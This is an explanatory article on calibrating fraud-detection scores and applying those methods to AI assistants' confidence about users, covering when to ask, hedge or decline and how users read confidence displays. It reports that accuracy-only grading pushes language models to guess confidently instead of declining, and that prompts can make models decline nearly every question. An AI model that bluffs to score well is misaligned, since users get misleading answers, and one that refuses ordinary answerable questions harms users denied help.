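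The conversion needs only harmless cases, which are plentiful. On the public card dataset, Berlin set the scale with 59,706 genuine payments and tested it on 139,315 other genuine payments. The threshold meant to flag 0.1% of these payments flagged 0.1005%, and the one meant to flag 0.01% flagged 0.0093%. In the detector's original scores, those two thresholds were 0.0207 and 0.9993, which shows how hard raw scores can be to interpret.

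The second result is based on only 13 payments, so the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test also used a single model and didn't split the data by date, so it doesn't show how accurate the scale stays after the model is retrained or as genuine customers change their habits.

A score on this scale is still not a probability of fraud. With a threshold of 0.50, 59% of the flagged payments in the public dataset would be fraudulent. If fraud became ten times rarer and the detector worked equally well, the same threshold would still give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 13% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent.

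### Why the correction fails for synthetic cases

A developer can balance the data by adding artificial frauds instead of discarding genuine payments. A method called SMOTE creates them by blending the characteristics of similar real frauds. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared SMOTE with undersampling on five public datasets, none of them about card fraud. The average ECE was 0.052 with the original data, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling.

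Liu then applied a version of the correction formula to SMOTE models built with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, so the correction didn't help. Isotonic regression reduced ECE to 0.026, but AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because recalibration leaves less data for training.

Liu's explanation, offered as a hypothesis, is that the formula assumes balancing has changed only the number of frauds. Undersampling meets this condition, but SMOTE also changes what the frauds look like, since it invents many of them.

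The paper's figures also suggest a simpler reason. The same kind of model had an ECE of 0.082 before any balancing, so most of the error did not come from SMOTE and the formula could not remove it. Because SMOTE had inflated the scores only slightly, a correction designed for full inflation would push them too low. This would explain why the correction more than doubled the error on one dataset, from 0.035 to 0.082.

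Liu also tries to separate two effects of undersampling, the change in the base rate and the loss of data. On a dataset with 70 ordinary cases for every rare one, undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. A control model trained on about 50 cases had an ECE of 0.397, and Liu concludes that the small training set caused the error. But those 50 cases were also balanced, so the control model had the same wrong base rate, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

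These results apply when a developer adds invented user corrections to a small set of real ones. A language model can write thousands of plausible wrong claims about imaginary users, but these may differ from the wrong claims an assistant really makes. No formula based on the number of invented claims can correct for that difference. The developer would need real, checked claims to recalibrate the scores.

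### Blocked payments have no label

All these methods need outcomes, but a fraud system prevents many of the most useful ones. If Radar blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Manapat describes a company that ignores how blocking payments changes its training data. Its first model works well and blocks most of the obvious fraud. A year later, the company trains a new model on the payments that went through, which contain little obvious fraud to learn from. The new model does much worse, even though the company used the same method. Fraudsters adapt, but Manapat says this doesn't explain such a large drop.

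His solution is to let a small random share of the high-scoring payments through. In his invented example, a system processes a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets 5% of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through as normal. The threshold therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

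Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat suggests letting through mostly payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain. Each payment let through then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of getting through, so one with a 20% chance counts five times. This can make the estimates unstable. If the system lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts 10,000 times and can shift the results by itself.

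The payments also have to be independent. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends treating the whole checkout session as one case.

Stripe still does something similar. It says that for "a small subset of payments" it changes the reported risk score to measure its models and gather data for new ones. It doesn't describe the method, but a shop's rules act on the reported score, so lowering the score of a risky payment could let it through and reveal whether it was fraudulent. Because of these changes, a shop can't be sure that any one score is the model's real estimate.

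Random selection helps even when people investigate every case they select. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that insurers who always investigate the cases most likely to be fraudulent can end up with wrong beliefs about what fraud looks like, however many cases they investigate. One alternative is to choose cases at random but give suspicious ones a higher chance of being picked.

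Sometimes random exceptions can't be made. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Nobody ever observes whether some patients would have recovered, and which patients these are can depend on the same medical judgments that the model is supposed to support. The researchers use ordinary measures for patients with a clear outcome, and for the rest they use experts' estimates of what would have happened.

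### Drift, and scores that change outcomes

A calibrated fraud score stops being calibrated when the fraud rate changes. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses nine weeks of payments from a working fraud system, with 38 frauds in the quietest week and 235 in the busiest. If the frauds look the same but become six times as common, the odds of fraud for any given payment also become about six times as high, and a score calibrated in the quietest week will be far too low.

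The ranking can deteriorate too. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour (2026) trained a model to detect illicit Bitcoin transactions and tested it on two later periods. AUROC fell from 0.977 in the first to 0.853 in the second, while the share of labeled transactions that were illicit fell from 8.6% to 4.6%. Recalibration can adjust for the lower base rate but not for the weaker ranking.

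Scores can also affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose Radar scores a payment 68 and sends it for review, and the shop becomes suspicious and refunds it. The cardholder then has no reason to dispute the payment. The flag looks like a false alarm in the records, although the score may have prevented a dispute.

Lu (2026) concludes in *One Probability, Two Roles* that calibration depends on both the forecasts and whatever produces the outcomes, including any actions people take because of the forecasts. A claim that a system is calibrated should therefore specify the conditions under which it holds, such as "when nobody acts on the score".

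This applies directly to assistants that act for their users. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that a user loves Italian food and keeps booking Italian restaurants. He goes along with it, and the receipts collect in his mailbox. The assistant then finds ten recorded facts that support its inference, but it caused all of them. If the source field in a memory entry also recorded which bookings the assistant had suggested, the system could give them little or no weight.

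### Which practices work for claims about a user

| | Card fraud | Claims about a user |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A payment is fraudulent, or leads to a dispute | A claim is wrong, or no longer true |
| Base rate | About 1 in 1,000 payments at Stripe | Much higher: about 1 in 4 in the email study of General User Models |
| Source of the label | The cardholder, the bank or the shop | The user, or a record that settles the matter |
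| Delay | Up to about two months | From seconds to never |
| Number of cases | Billions, in a standard format | Many across all users, but at most a few dozen checked claims for each |
| Reader of the score | The shop's rules and reviewers | The user, or the assistant when deciding what to do |
| Cost of an error | Money, with a fairly clear amount | Anything from a dull restaurant suggestion to a missed flight |
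| Adversary | Thieves who adapt to the system | Usually none, though scam emails can plant false claims |

The correction for sampling carries over most easily. Suppose 90% of an assistant's claims are right, and a developer builds a training set from all the wrong claims and a random ninth of the right ones. Half the claims in the set are then wrong. If the resulting model gives a claim a 50% chance of being wrong, the formula with β = 1/9 turns that into 10%, so the assistant's confidence in the claim should be 90%. Without the correction, the assistant's stated confidence would generally be too low.

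The cost threshold also works for claims if the developer has real probabilities and can put rough values on the two kinds of error. Monitoring for drift carries over too, because a new underlying model may give different confidence figures for the same evidence. The developer should recalibrate after such a change before relying on the old thresholds. With a few hundred checked claims, a two-parameter method such as Platt scaling on log odds is probably safer than isotonic regression.

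Developers can copy Manapat's record-keeping as well. For each payment, his system logs the original score, the chance of letting the payment through, the action it would normally have taken and the action it took. An assistant that keeps only the latest confidence figure for each claim can't later check whether the original figure was justified.

Treating a lack of complaints as a sign that all is well is the practice that carries over least to personal assistants. A payment that goes undisputed for two months is probably genuine, because the cardholder has received a statement listing it and has a financial reason to complain. A user gets no regular list of what his assistant has assumed about him, and he may never notice a claim that an answer only implies.

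*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) offers a way to handle some missing labels. It treats a confirmed fraud as reliable but a missing confirmation as no guarantee of anything. If a share η of frauds goes unconfirmed, then

chance of a confirmed fraud = (1 − η) × chance of fraud

In the same way, if users correct 3% of claims but notice only one in five wrong claims, the true error rate is 3%/0.2 = 15%. This assumes every error has the same chance of being noticed, which is unlikely for personal claims. Users will probably notice a wrong flight time more often than a wrong theory about why they play golf.

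Suppose an assistant makes 500 claims about dates and addresses and 500 about tastes and motives. Users correct 80% of the errors of the first type and 10% of the errors of the second:

| | Dates and addresses | Tastes and motives |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong claims | 25 | 150 |
| Corrections | 20 | 15 |
| Error rate if silence means "right" | 4% | 3% |
| Error rate after dividing by the average correction rate (20%) | 20% | 15% |
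| True error rate | 5% | 30% |

A developer who treated silence as approval would conclude that the assistant was slightly more accurate about motives than about dates, but its error rate for motives is six times as high. Dividing the number of corrections by the average correction rate gives the right total, 175 errors, but still makes the assistant look more accurate about motives. Recalibrating on these corrections would raise the assistant's confidence in its claims about motives, which deserve more doubt.

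Users' corrections can also mislead in the other direction. A user may delete a true claim because he finds it embarrassing or doesn't want the assistant to store it. If the delete button doesn't ask for a reason, the system will record the true claim as an error.

Manapat's random sampling can keep the sample from depending on which errors the user happens to notice. Instead of waiting for corrections, the assistant can pick a small random share of its claims, including ones it would normally withhold, and ask the user whether they are right. If it asks about 5% of the claims it withholds, each answer counts 20 times, just like the payments that Stripe lets through. The questions take some of the user's attention, and the number of checked claims a test needs limits how precise the results can be.

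The assistant should randomize which claims it checks rather than alter the confidence it displays, as Stripe does with its scores. A shop that sees an altered score loses a little money at worst, and it sees thousands of other scores. But a user who sees "95% sure" beside a claim about his own life is likely to take the number at face value.

Random checks still depend on users answering. If people answer questions about dates but ignore questions about their motives, the missing labels will again be mostly of one type. The developer should therefore record unanswered questions and report results separately for each type of claim, because an average over all the answers would mostly reflect the claims that are easiest to confirm.

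## Deciding whether to state, hedge, ask or decline

A confidence figure matters only if it changes what the assistant does. An assistant that is 80% sure its user likes Thai food can state the claim, state it with the evidence, ask the user, look for more evidence, or decline to act on the claim. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how bad an error would be.

### When a question is worth asking

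The basic rule is to ask when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

Like the threshold for blocking a card payment, the threshold for asking depends on a ratio, in this case the inconvenience of asking divided by the harm an error would cause.

If the annoyance of answering one question counts as 1 unit of harm and a poor restaurant suggestion counts as 2, the assistant should ask about the user's tastes only when the chance of error is above 50%. At 80% confidence, the expected harm from an error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, below the 1 for asking, so the assistant should make the suggestion without asking.

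Now suppose the assistant is ordering a meal and relying on the claim that the user has no food allergy. If an error carries a loss of 100 and asking carries a loss of 1, the chance of error above which the assistant should ask falls to 1%. Even at 98% confidence, the expected loss from not asking is 2, so the assistant should ask.

The allergy case also needs much more accurate confidence figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 21% of the time when it gave a confidence of 100. An assistant that took such figures literally would never ask about an allergy. For restaurants the same mistake is harmless, because the implied error rate of 0% and the actual rate of 21% are both well below 50%.

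The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalized assistants, allows for wrong answers, which raises the threshold:

ask if chance of error > (cost of asking / cost of an error) + chance that the answer is wrong

If one answer in 200 about allergies is wrong, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.5%.

The rule also applies to each use of a claim separately. But if the assistant will rely on the same 80% claim for ten restaurant suggestions, the total expected loss is up to 4, and asking the user once is worthwhile.

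### Cheaper options than a question

Stating a claim with its basis, as in "You booked Thai twice last month, so I've picked a Thai place", gives the user a chance to catch an error without requiring a reply. Suppose reading the extra words adds a loss of 0.1 and the user catches half the errors. The table shows the expected loss for each option.

| Claim | Chance of error | State it | State it with its basis | Ask |
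|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Thai food | 5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Likes Thai food | 20% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Has no allergy | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Has no allergy | 1.5% | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Has no allergy | 5% | 5.00 | 2.60 | 1 |

With these numbers, giving the basis raises the threshold for asking from 1% to 1.8% for an allergy and from 50% to 90% for restaurants. The assistant would therefore hardly ever need to ask about restaurants.

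Sometimes one action works whatever the answer is. If the user would be almost as happy with a dish that contains no nuts, ordering it is cheaper than asking about a nut allergy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, cover such cases with a more general rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The assistant asks a question only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, that value is zero, however unsure the assistant is.

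Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a fixed confidence threshold, which developers have to retune whenever the stakes change. But the method gets its probabilities from the language model, so if the model is overconfident, the method will undervalue asking questions.

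The assistant can also search the user's records before asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how each failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. If the answer is in the records with probability *p*, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there, the chance of success after *k* failures is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

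With p = 60% and α = 50%, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails, a second succeeds 21% of the time, and if that also fails, a third succeeds 14% of the time. If each search carries a penalty of 0.2 and a successful search avoids a question with a penalty of 1, the assistant should search up to twice and ask if both searches fail.

An assistant with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, since the user can reply while it does that work. The model treats every search result as correct, but a search of a mailbox full of old addresses could return an outdated one.

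### Checking a memory before acting on it

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to stored memories. In its example, an assistant has a shipping address the user gave it sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. The assistant can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

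Suppose the chance that the address is wrong really is 28%, declining to send the parcel costs 10, and a check costs 1 and gives the right result 90% of the time. The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

- If a lost parcel costs less than about 17, the assistant should send it.
- If it costs between 17 and about 206, the assistant should check first.
- If it costs more than 206, the assistant should decline without checking.

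In the last range, checking isn't worthwhile because the address still has a 4% chance of being wrong after the check confirms it. For a parcel worth 206, that is an expected loss of about 8.5, too close to the cost of declining to justify the cost of the check. If the check were always right, it would be worthwhile for a parcel of any value, as long as it cost less than 7.2.

The AMV-Guard system examines each proposed action that would change something. A language model and a set of rules list the action's premises, which are the claims that must be true for it to work. Sending a text message, for example, requires the right phone number and a mobile connection.

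The system then uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that each supporting memory is wrong. The numerical features include the memory's age, how much the system trusts its source, how many items support or contradict it, whether it links to its origin, how many premises depend on it, and the recorded or stated confidence. Other features describe the type of memory and action. The researchers left out names and other identifiers so that the model couldn't memorize particular cases.

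They recalibrated the estimates, choosing among Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a third method. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.319 to 0.082, and the Brier score fell from 0.319 to 0.209. A system that was certain of every memory and wrong about 31.9% of them would get both starting figures. If that happened here, giving every memory 68.1% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.217, so the calibrated estimates were only slightly better than a constant.

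Even so, calibration changed the system's decisions. In a single pass without replanning, the system with uncalibrated confidence ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.8% of cases, while the system with calibrated estimates approved no harmful actions.

A loss function then separately weighs a failed task, a message to the wrong recipient, a policy violation and other failures. The researchers fitted the weights for the first three from training data. Each type of failure counts once per action, even if several premises could cause it. The system acts only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of serious harm is at most 5%.

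The system chooses checks by whether they could change its decision, and it plans up to two checks ahead. If both the phone number and the connection are in doubt, confirming only one may not justify sending a message, so a system that plans one check ahead can assign no value to either check. On development data, planning two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions that the system approved from 17% to 100%.

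The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and phone settings. The assistant first stored facts it had observed. The researchers then secretly changed some of those facts, or made the checks unreliable, and had the assistant act from memory. They made 3,520 cases this way and kept 640 for the test, which they ran three times.

They compared AMV-Guard with simpler rules and with adapted versions of two earlier methods. One, EnvProbe, picks beliefs to check by their age, uncertainty and importance. The other, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), weighs the downsides of gathering information and stresses calibrated starting probabilities. The fixed plan in the table has the same information as AMV-Guard but doesn't change its choice of checks as results come in.

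| Method | Harmful actions approved | Average checking cost | Tasks completed | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| EnvProbe | 49.0% | 2.02 | 74.5% | 87.0% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 63.6% | 0.12 | 67.7% | 96.9% |
| Fixed plan of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 44.2% |

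AMV-Guard cost 34% less than the fixed plan. It approved every safe action and, like the fixed plan, no harmful ones, so adapting the checks saved money but didn't prevent more harm. "Check everything" did worse partly because it didn't account for the remaining risk before acting.

The rule that always acts completed 68% of tasks and caused harm in 69% of episodes, so at least 37% of episodes count as both completed and harmful. Two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, probably far more than in ordinary use, which makes checking look more valuable than it would normally be.

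The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where 19% of proposed actions were harmful. AMV-Guard cost 21% less than the fixed plan but approved harmful actions in 15 of 190 cases, almost as many as the fixed plan's 16. It completed 28% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the fixed plan and 35.5% for always acting. The test combined each action's premises into one, so it didn't measure whether the system could identify them.

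In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and memories the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of cases when the loss was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. It approved harmful actions in 64.2% of cases at the medium level and in none at the high level. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on the loss function, which someone has to set by hand if the developer has no data on consequences. All the users were simulated, and the tests didn't count delayed harm or damage to reputations.

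### Why models guess, and how to reward declining

Language models often give an answer when they should decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that one reason is how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Guessing is always the better strategy, so developers who choose models by these scores favor models that guess.

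The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

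The same bias can lead developers to reject improvements. The researchers had four models answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score with a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9, and 99%, as in the allergy case, for a penalty of 99. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

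The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much the tests contribute to guessing in today's models. It also applies to assistants. If a developer counts only completed bookings, an assistant earns a point for a booking based on a lucky guess but nothing for asking a sensible question.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried changing the incentives in the prompt without retraining the model. The prompt announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a confidence figure and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when

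p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 70%

Whenever a model declined, the researchers made it guess to see whether it would have answered correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini originally answered 97% of questions and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 19% of those it would have got right.

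For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method that answers only the questions with the highest stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% of its answers wrong when it gave the same number of answers. I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama 3 8B, an older, small model. The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% in how well models choose what to decline is the average of −8%, 16% and 78% for the three models, so it comes mostly from Llama.

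GPT-5 mini also didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. In a separate test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised the threshold to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for declining had a much larger effect. Telling a model that an allergy mistake carries a penalty of 100 may therefore do little, and having the assistant's software apply the threshold is safer.

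I-CALM's tests used short factual questions with one correct answer. They don't show how well the prompt would work for claims about a user.

### Too many questions, too many hedges, and silent assumptions

An assistant that asks about everything soon tires the user, who starts approving things without reading them and gives less reliable answers. Saving the answers helps, as long as each entry also records the question.

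It is just as easy to make a model decline too often. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and Llama 0.2%. Hedging every claim is similarly unhelpful, because it doesn't help the user decide which claims to check. The assistant should hedge a claim only when the hedge could change what the user does.

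Actions are harder, because they may contain no sentence to hedge. An assistant that orders dinner silently assumes an address, a time, a number of people and what they can eat. The risks also add up. If an order depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each error does 10 units of harm and a question does 1, asking about a single assumption isn't worthwhile, because the expected harm from it is only 0.5. The expected harm from all five is 2.5, so a single confirmation that lists them all is worthwhile.

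This works only if the system can identify the premises an action depends on. In a separate test on familiar types of action, AMV-Guard found every critical premise and approved no harmful actions. In unfamiliar subject areas, it found 92% of critical premises and approved harmful actions in 15% of cases. Its rules alone found only 13% of those premises, so the system depended heavily on the language model to find others. A food order has a field for the address but may have none for allergies, so a developer would need to add a premise about allergies to every food order.

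## Wording and displaying confidence, and what users do with it

An assistant can show doubt about a claim with a percentage, a hedging word, a label, a citation or a panel of evidence. These forms give the user different information, and some can make a doubtful claim look certain.

### One travel answer in five forms

Suppose a user asks when he is flying to Lisbon. An airline's email of 2 April confirms a seat on 14 May, but on 20 April he wrote in a chat that he might move the trip back a week. The assistant has found no email about a change, and it estimates an 80% chance that he is still flying on 14 May.

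| Form | The answer | What the user doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "You're flying to Lisbon on 14 May (80% sure)." | Where the doubt comes from |
| Hedging word | "You're probably flying to Lisbon on 14 May." | How large the doubt is, or where it comes from |
| Labels | "From your email: you booked Lisbon for 14 May. I'm inferring that you haven't moved the trip." | Why he might have moved it |
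| Inline citation | "You're flying to Lisbon on 14 May (airline email, 2 April)." | That there is any doubt |
| Expandable evidence | "You're flying to Lisbon on 14 May", with a button that opens the email, the chat message and the result of the search for changes | That there is any doubt, unless he presses the button |

The user can see from the percentage or the hedging word that the assistant is unsure, but not whether it is unsure of the date, the destination or whether he is going at all. The citation is the most misleading form here because it points to a real email that supports the date but omits the chat message that gives reason for doubt. A citation display should therefore include evidence both for and against a claim.

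The labels work better because they separate the recorded fact in an answer from the inference. But a label can be wrong. "You told me" fits something the user wrote about himself, but not a job advert he pasted into the chat, although both are in his messages.

An assistant can convey most of what the user needs to know about its confidence in a plain sentence, without a special display, a number or a hedging word: "You booked Lisbon for 14 May, but on 20 April you said you might move it, and I can't find a new booking." The user knows whether he moved the trip, so he can settle the question as soon as he reads it.

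### What readers take from the wording

Calibration compares an assistant's confidence with its accuracy. Once the assistant puts its confidence into words, the reader's resulting confidence also matters.

Suppose an assistant uses "probably" for claims it gives 70%, and 70% of them are right. The assistant is perfectly calibrated. But if readers take "probably" to mean 90%, the earlier formula gives their expected squared error as

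(0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.25

They would get the same score by treating every claim as a coin flip, so the wording has removed any benefit they could have gained from a calibrated assistant.

A developer can measure this gap by showing people claims in the product's actual wording and asking how likely each one is to be right. The developer can then apply the usual measures to the readers' estimates instead of the assistant's. The test should include unhedged claims, because readers may assume the assistant is nearly certain of them.

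Adding an explanation can also change how much people believe an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on this, including one in which Kim and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

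The same review describes lab studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong answers. But marking uncertain words in the text, or withholding a direct answer, often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their choices overall. A warning can make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. If it leads a user to reject ten wrong answers and thirty right ones, he relies less on the assistant but is worse off, unless accepting a wrong answer harms him more than three times as much as rejecting a right one.

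All these experiments used general questions. The user in the travel example already knows something about the answer, so he may use a warning better than someone reading about an unfamiliar subject.

### When trust falls but reliance doesn't

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 26 researchers. Each participant used two interfaces to question a language model about scientific papers and then edit text the model had written. One interface gave ordinary source citations. The other, PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into individual claims. It marked claims in an answer that the papers didn't support, and claims in the papers that the answer had left out.

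Participants trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail than after using the interface with ordinary citations. But they were about as confident in their edited text as before, and the amount of text they changed did not differ significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model's text to avoid a mentally demanding task. Participants liked the idea of seeing the claims and evidence, but the extra information cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

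The study measured reliance by edit distance, the number of characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. This is a rough measure of whether people checked the text. Correcting "Your flight to Lisbon leaves on 14 May." to "15 May" changes one character out of 39, or less than 3%, but it could keep someone from going to the airport on the wrong day. Someone who checked every claim and found one wrong date would look almost the same as someone who checked nothing. The result shows that PaperTrail didn't lead people to rewrite much more, but it doesn't show that they ignored it.

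In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether explanations help people recognize the better of two answers. For each of 30 questions, they generated a good response from relevant passages and a weaker one, either from partly relevant passages or from what the model had learned in training. Crowd workers said which response they trusted more, then judged the pair again after seeing it with an explanation. Some explanations listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to a passage, and some pointed out missing topics.

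Participants trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. They switched from the weaker response to the better one in 69 cases, 27 with links for each statement, 23 with lists of passages and 19 with notes on missing topics. The paper's introduction says that source attribution (the lists of passages) had the strongest effect on trust, which doesn't match these counts. With about 100 comparisons for each type of explanation, the differences are too small to rank the three types.

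These explanations were also much blunter than a real assistant's would be. Participants read that some of the weaker responses had "no traceable origin". Even so, they did not favor the better response in 135 of 300 comparisons. Their comments show that they often preferred the response that was clearer or gave more practical advice, regardless of its quality.

The 300 comparisons came from only 21 people, and the six who completed all five sets of questions supplied 180 of them. Participants also judged the same pair twice, with only an explanation added the second time, so they may have thought they were expected to change their minds.

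Participants dismissed sources on questions they saw as subjective, such as which Marvel movie is best. When an assistant makes a claim about a user's own tastes, the purpose of a source is instead to show the user why the assistant believes the claim.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied personal claims directly in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They adapted the General User Model to draw inferences from users' exported ChatGPT histories and show each user the inferences about them. Each inference linked to the facts behind it and to the messages those facts came from.

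Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States each attended a session of about 90 minutes. They explored the inferences and picked one that stood out in each of six categories, such as interests and relationships. The system then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. Participants rated both inferences on five-point scales for accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities. One person had only one inference about relationships, so participants rated 215 inferences instead of 216.

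Participants rated 166 of the inferences (77.2%) as accurate and 34 as inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often the system is right, because neither the participants nor the system picked inferences at random. Some of the wording was also easy to accept, such as "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick".

Most participants were more curious than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were uncomfortable far more often with inferences they rated inaccurate (22 of 34) than with those they rated accurate (15 of 166).

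Surprise also mattered. The table shows average comfort for three groups of inferences.

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive and least surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The groups are small, and the same people rated both surprise and comfort, so the table doesn't prove that reducing surprise would make people more comfortable. But the table does fit what participants told the researchers. When an inference surprised them, they objected more to not understanding how the system could know something than to what it knew. Adding a confidence figure wouldn't address that objection, because "You seem socially isolated (78% sure)" is just as mysterious as the same claim without the figure.

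The linked messages helped participants work out what had gone wrong. One had pasted in a job description, and the system had treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed ideas for a class called acting for business, and the system had inferred an interest in acting. A third had asked about something once, and the system had inferred a habit. In each case, the words were in the user's messages, so a citation would have been accurate, but the system had missed why the user had written or pasted them.

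Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting people see the evidence for each inference when they decide what to do about it. Their study supports this, but it can't show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had access to it. Participants had also agreed to look through the evidence and had time to do so, unlike someone who just wants to know when a flight leaves.

Seeing the evidence can be unpleasant. One participant saw an inference about her perseverance, based on messages from when she was caring for someone and taking demanding courses, and it brought back memories she hadn't expected to face. In such cases, keeping the evidence panel closed until the user opens it is kinder than displaying old messages automatically.

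The study also shows why users need more than a single "Is this right?" button. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. Some people wanted to correct a claim, some to keep a true claim private, and others to have a claim expire at the end of the chat. A display could offer "That's wrong", "True, but don't use it" and "Only for that conversation". The developer would also stop counting true claims that users had hidden as errors.

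### Numbers or words?

The main argument for stating confidence as a number is that the user may know what is at stake when the assistant doesn't. An 80% chance that he is flying on 14 May is good enough for deciding when to ask a neighbor to water his plants, but not for paying for a nonrefundable hotel room. "Probably" could mean 60% or 95%, which makes it harder to decide whether to pay. Numbers also make it possible to compare claims, and a developer can check the numbers against outcomes without first finding out how readers interpret a phrase.

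A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, and current models tend to give figures near the top of the scale. Even after recalibration, the figure is less precise than it looks. If a developer checks 100 claims that were given 80% confidence and finds that 80 were right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Such a check can't support the difference an assistant shows when it displays 83% for one claim and 79% for another.

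A confidence percentage should also be attached to a claim definite enough to be wrong. In the example from Monteiro and colleagues, the system gives 78% confidence to the inference that someone *may* feel work pressure. This hedges the claim twice, and it is hard to imagine what would count as one of the 22% of cases where it is false. An assistant that displays a percentage should first remove words such as "may" and "likely" from the claim.

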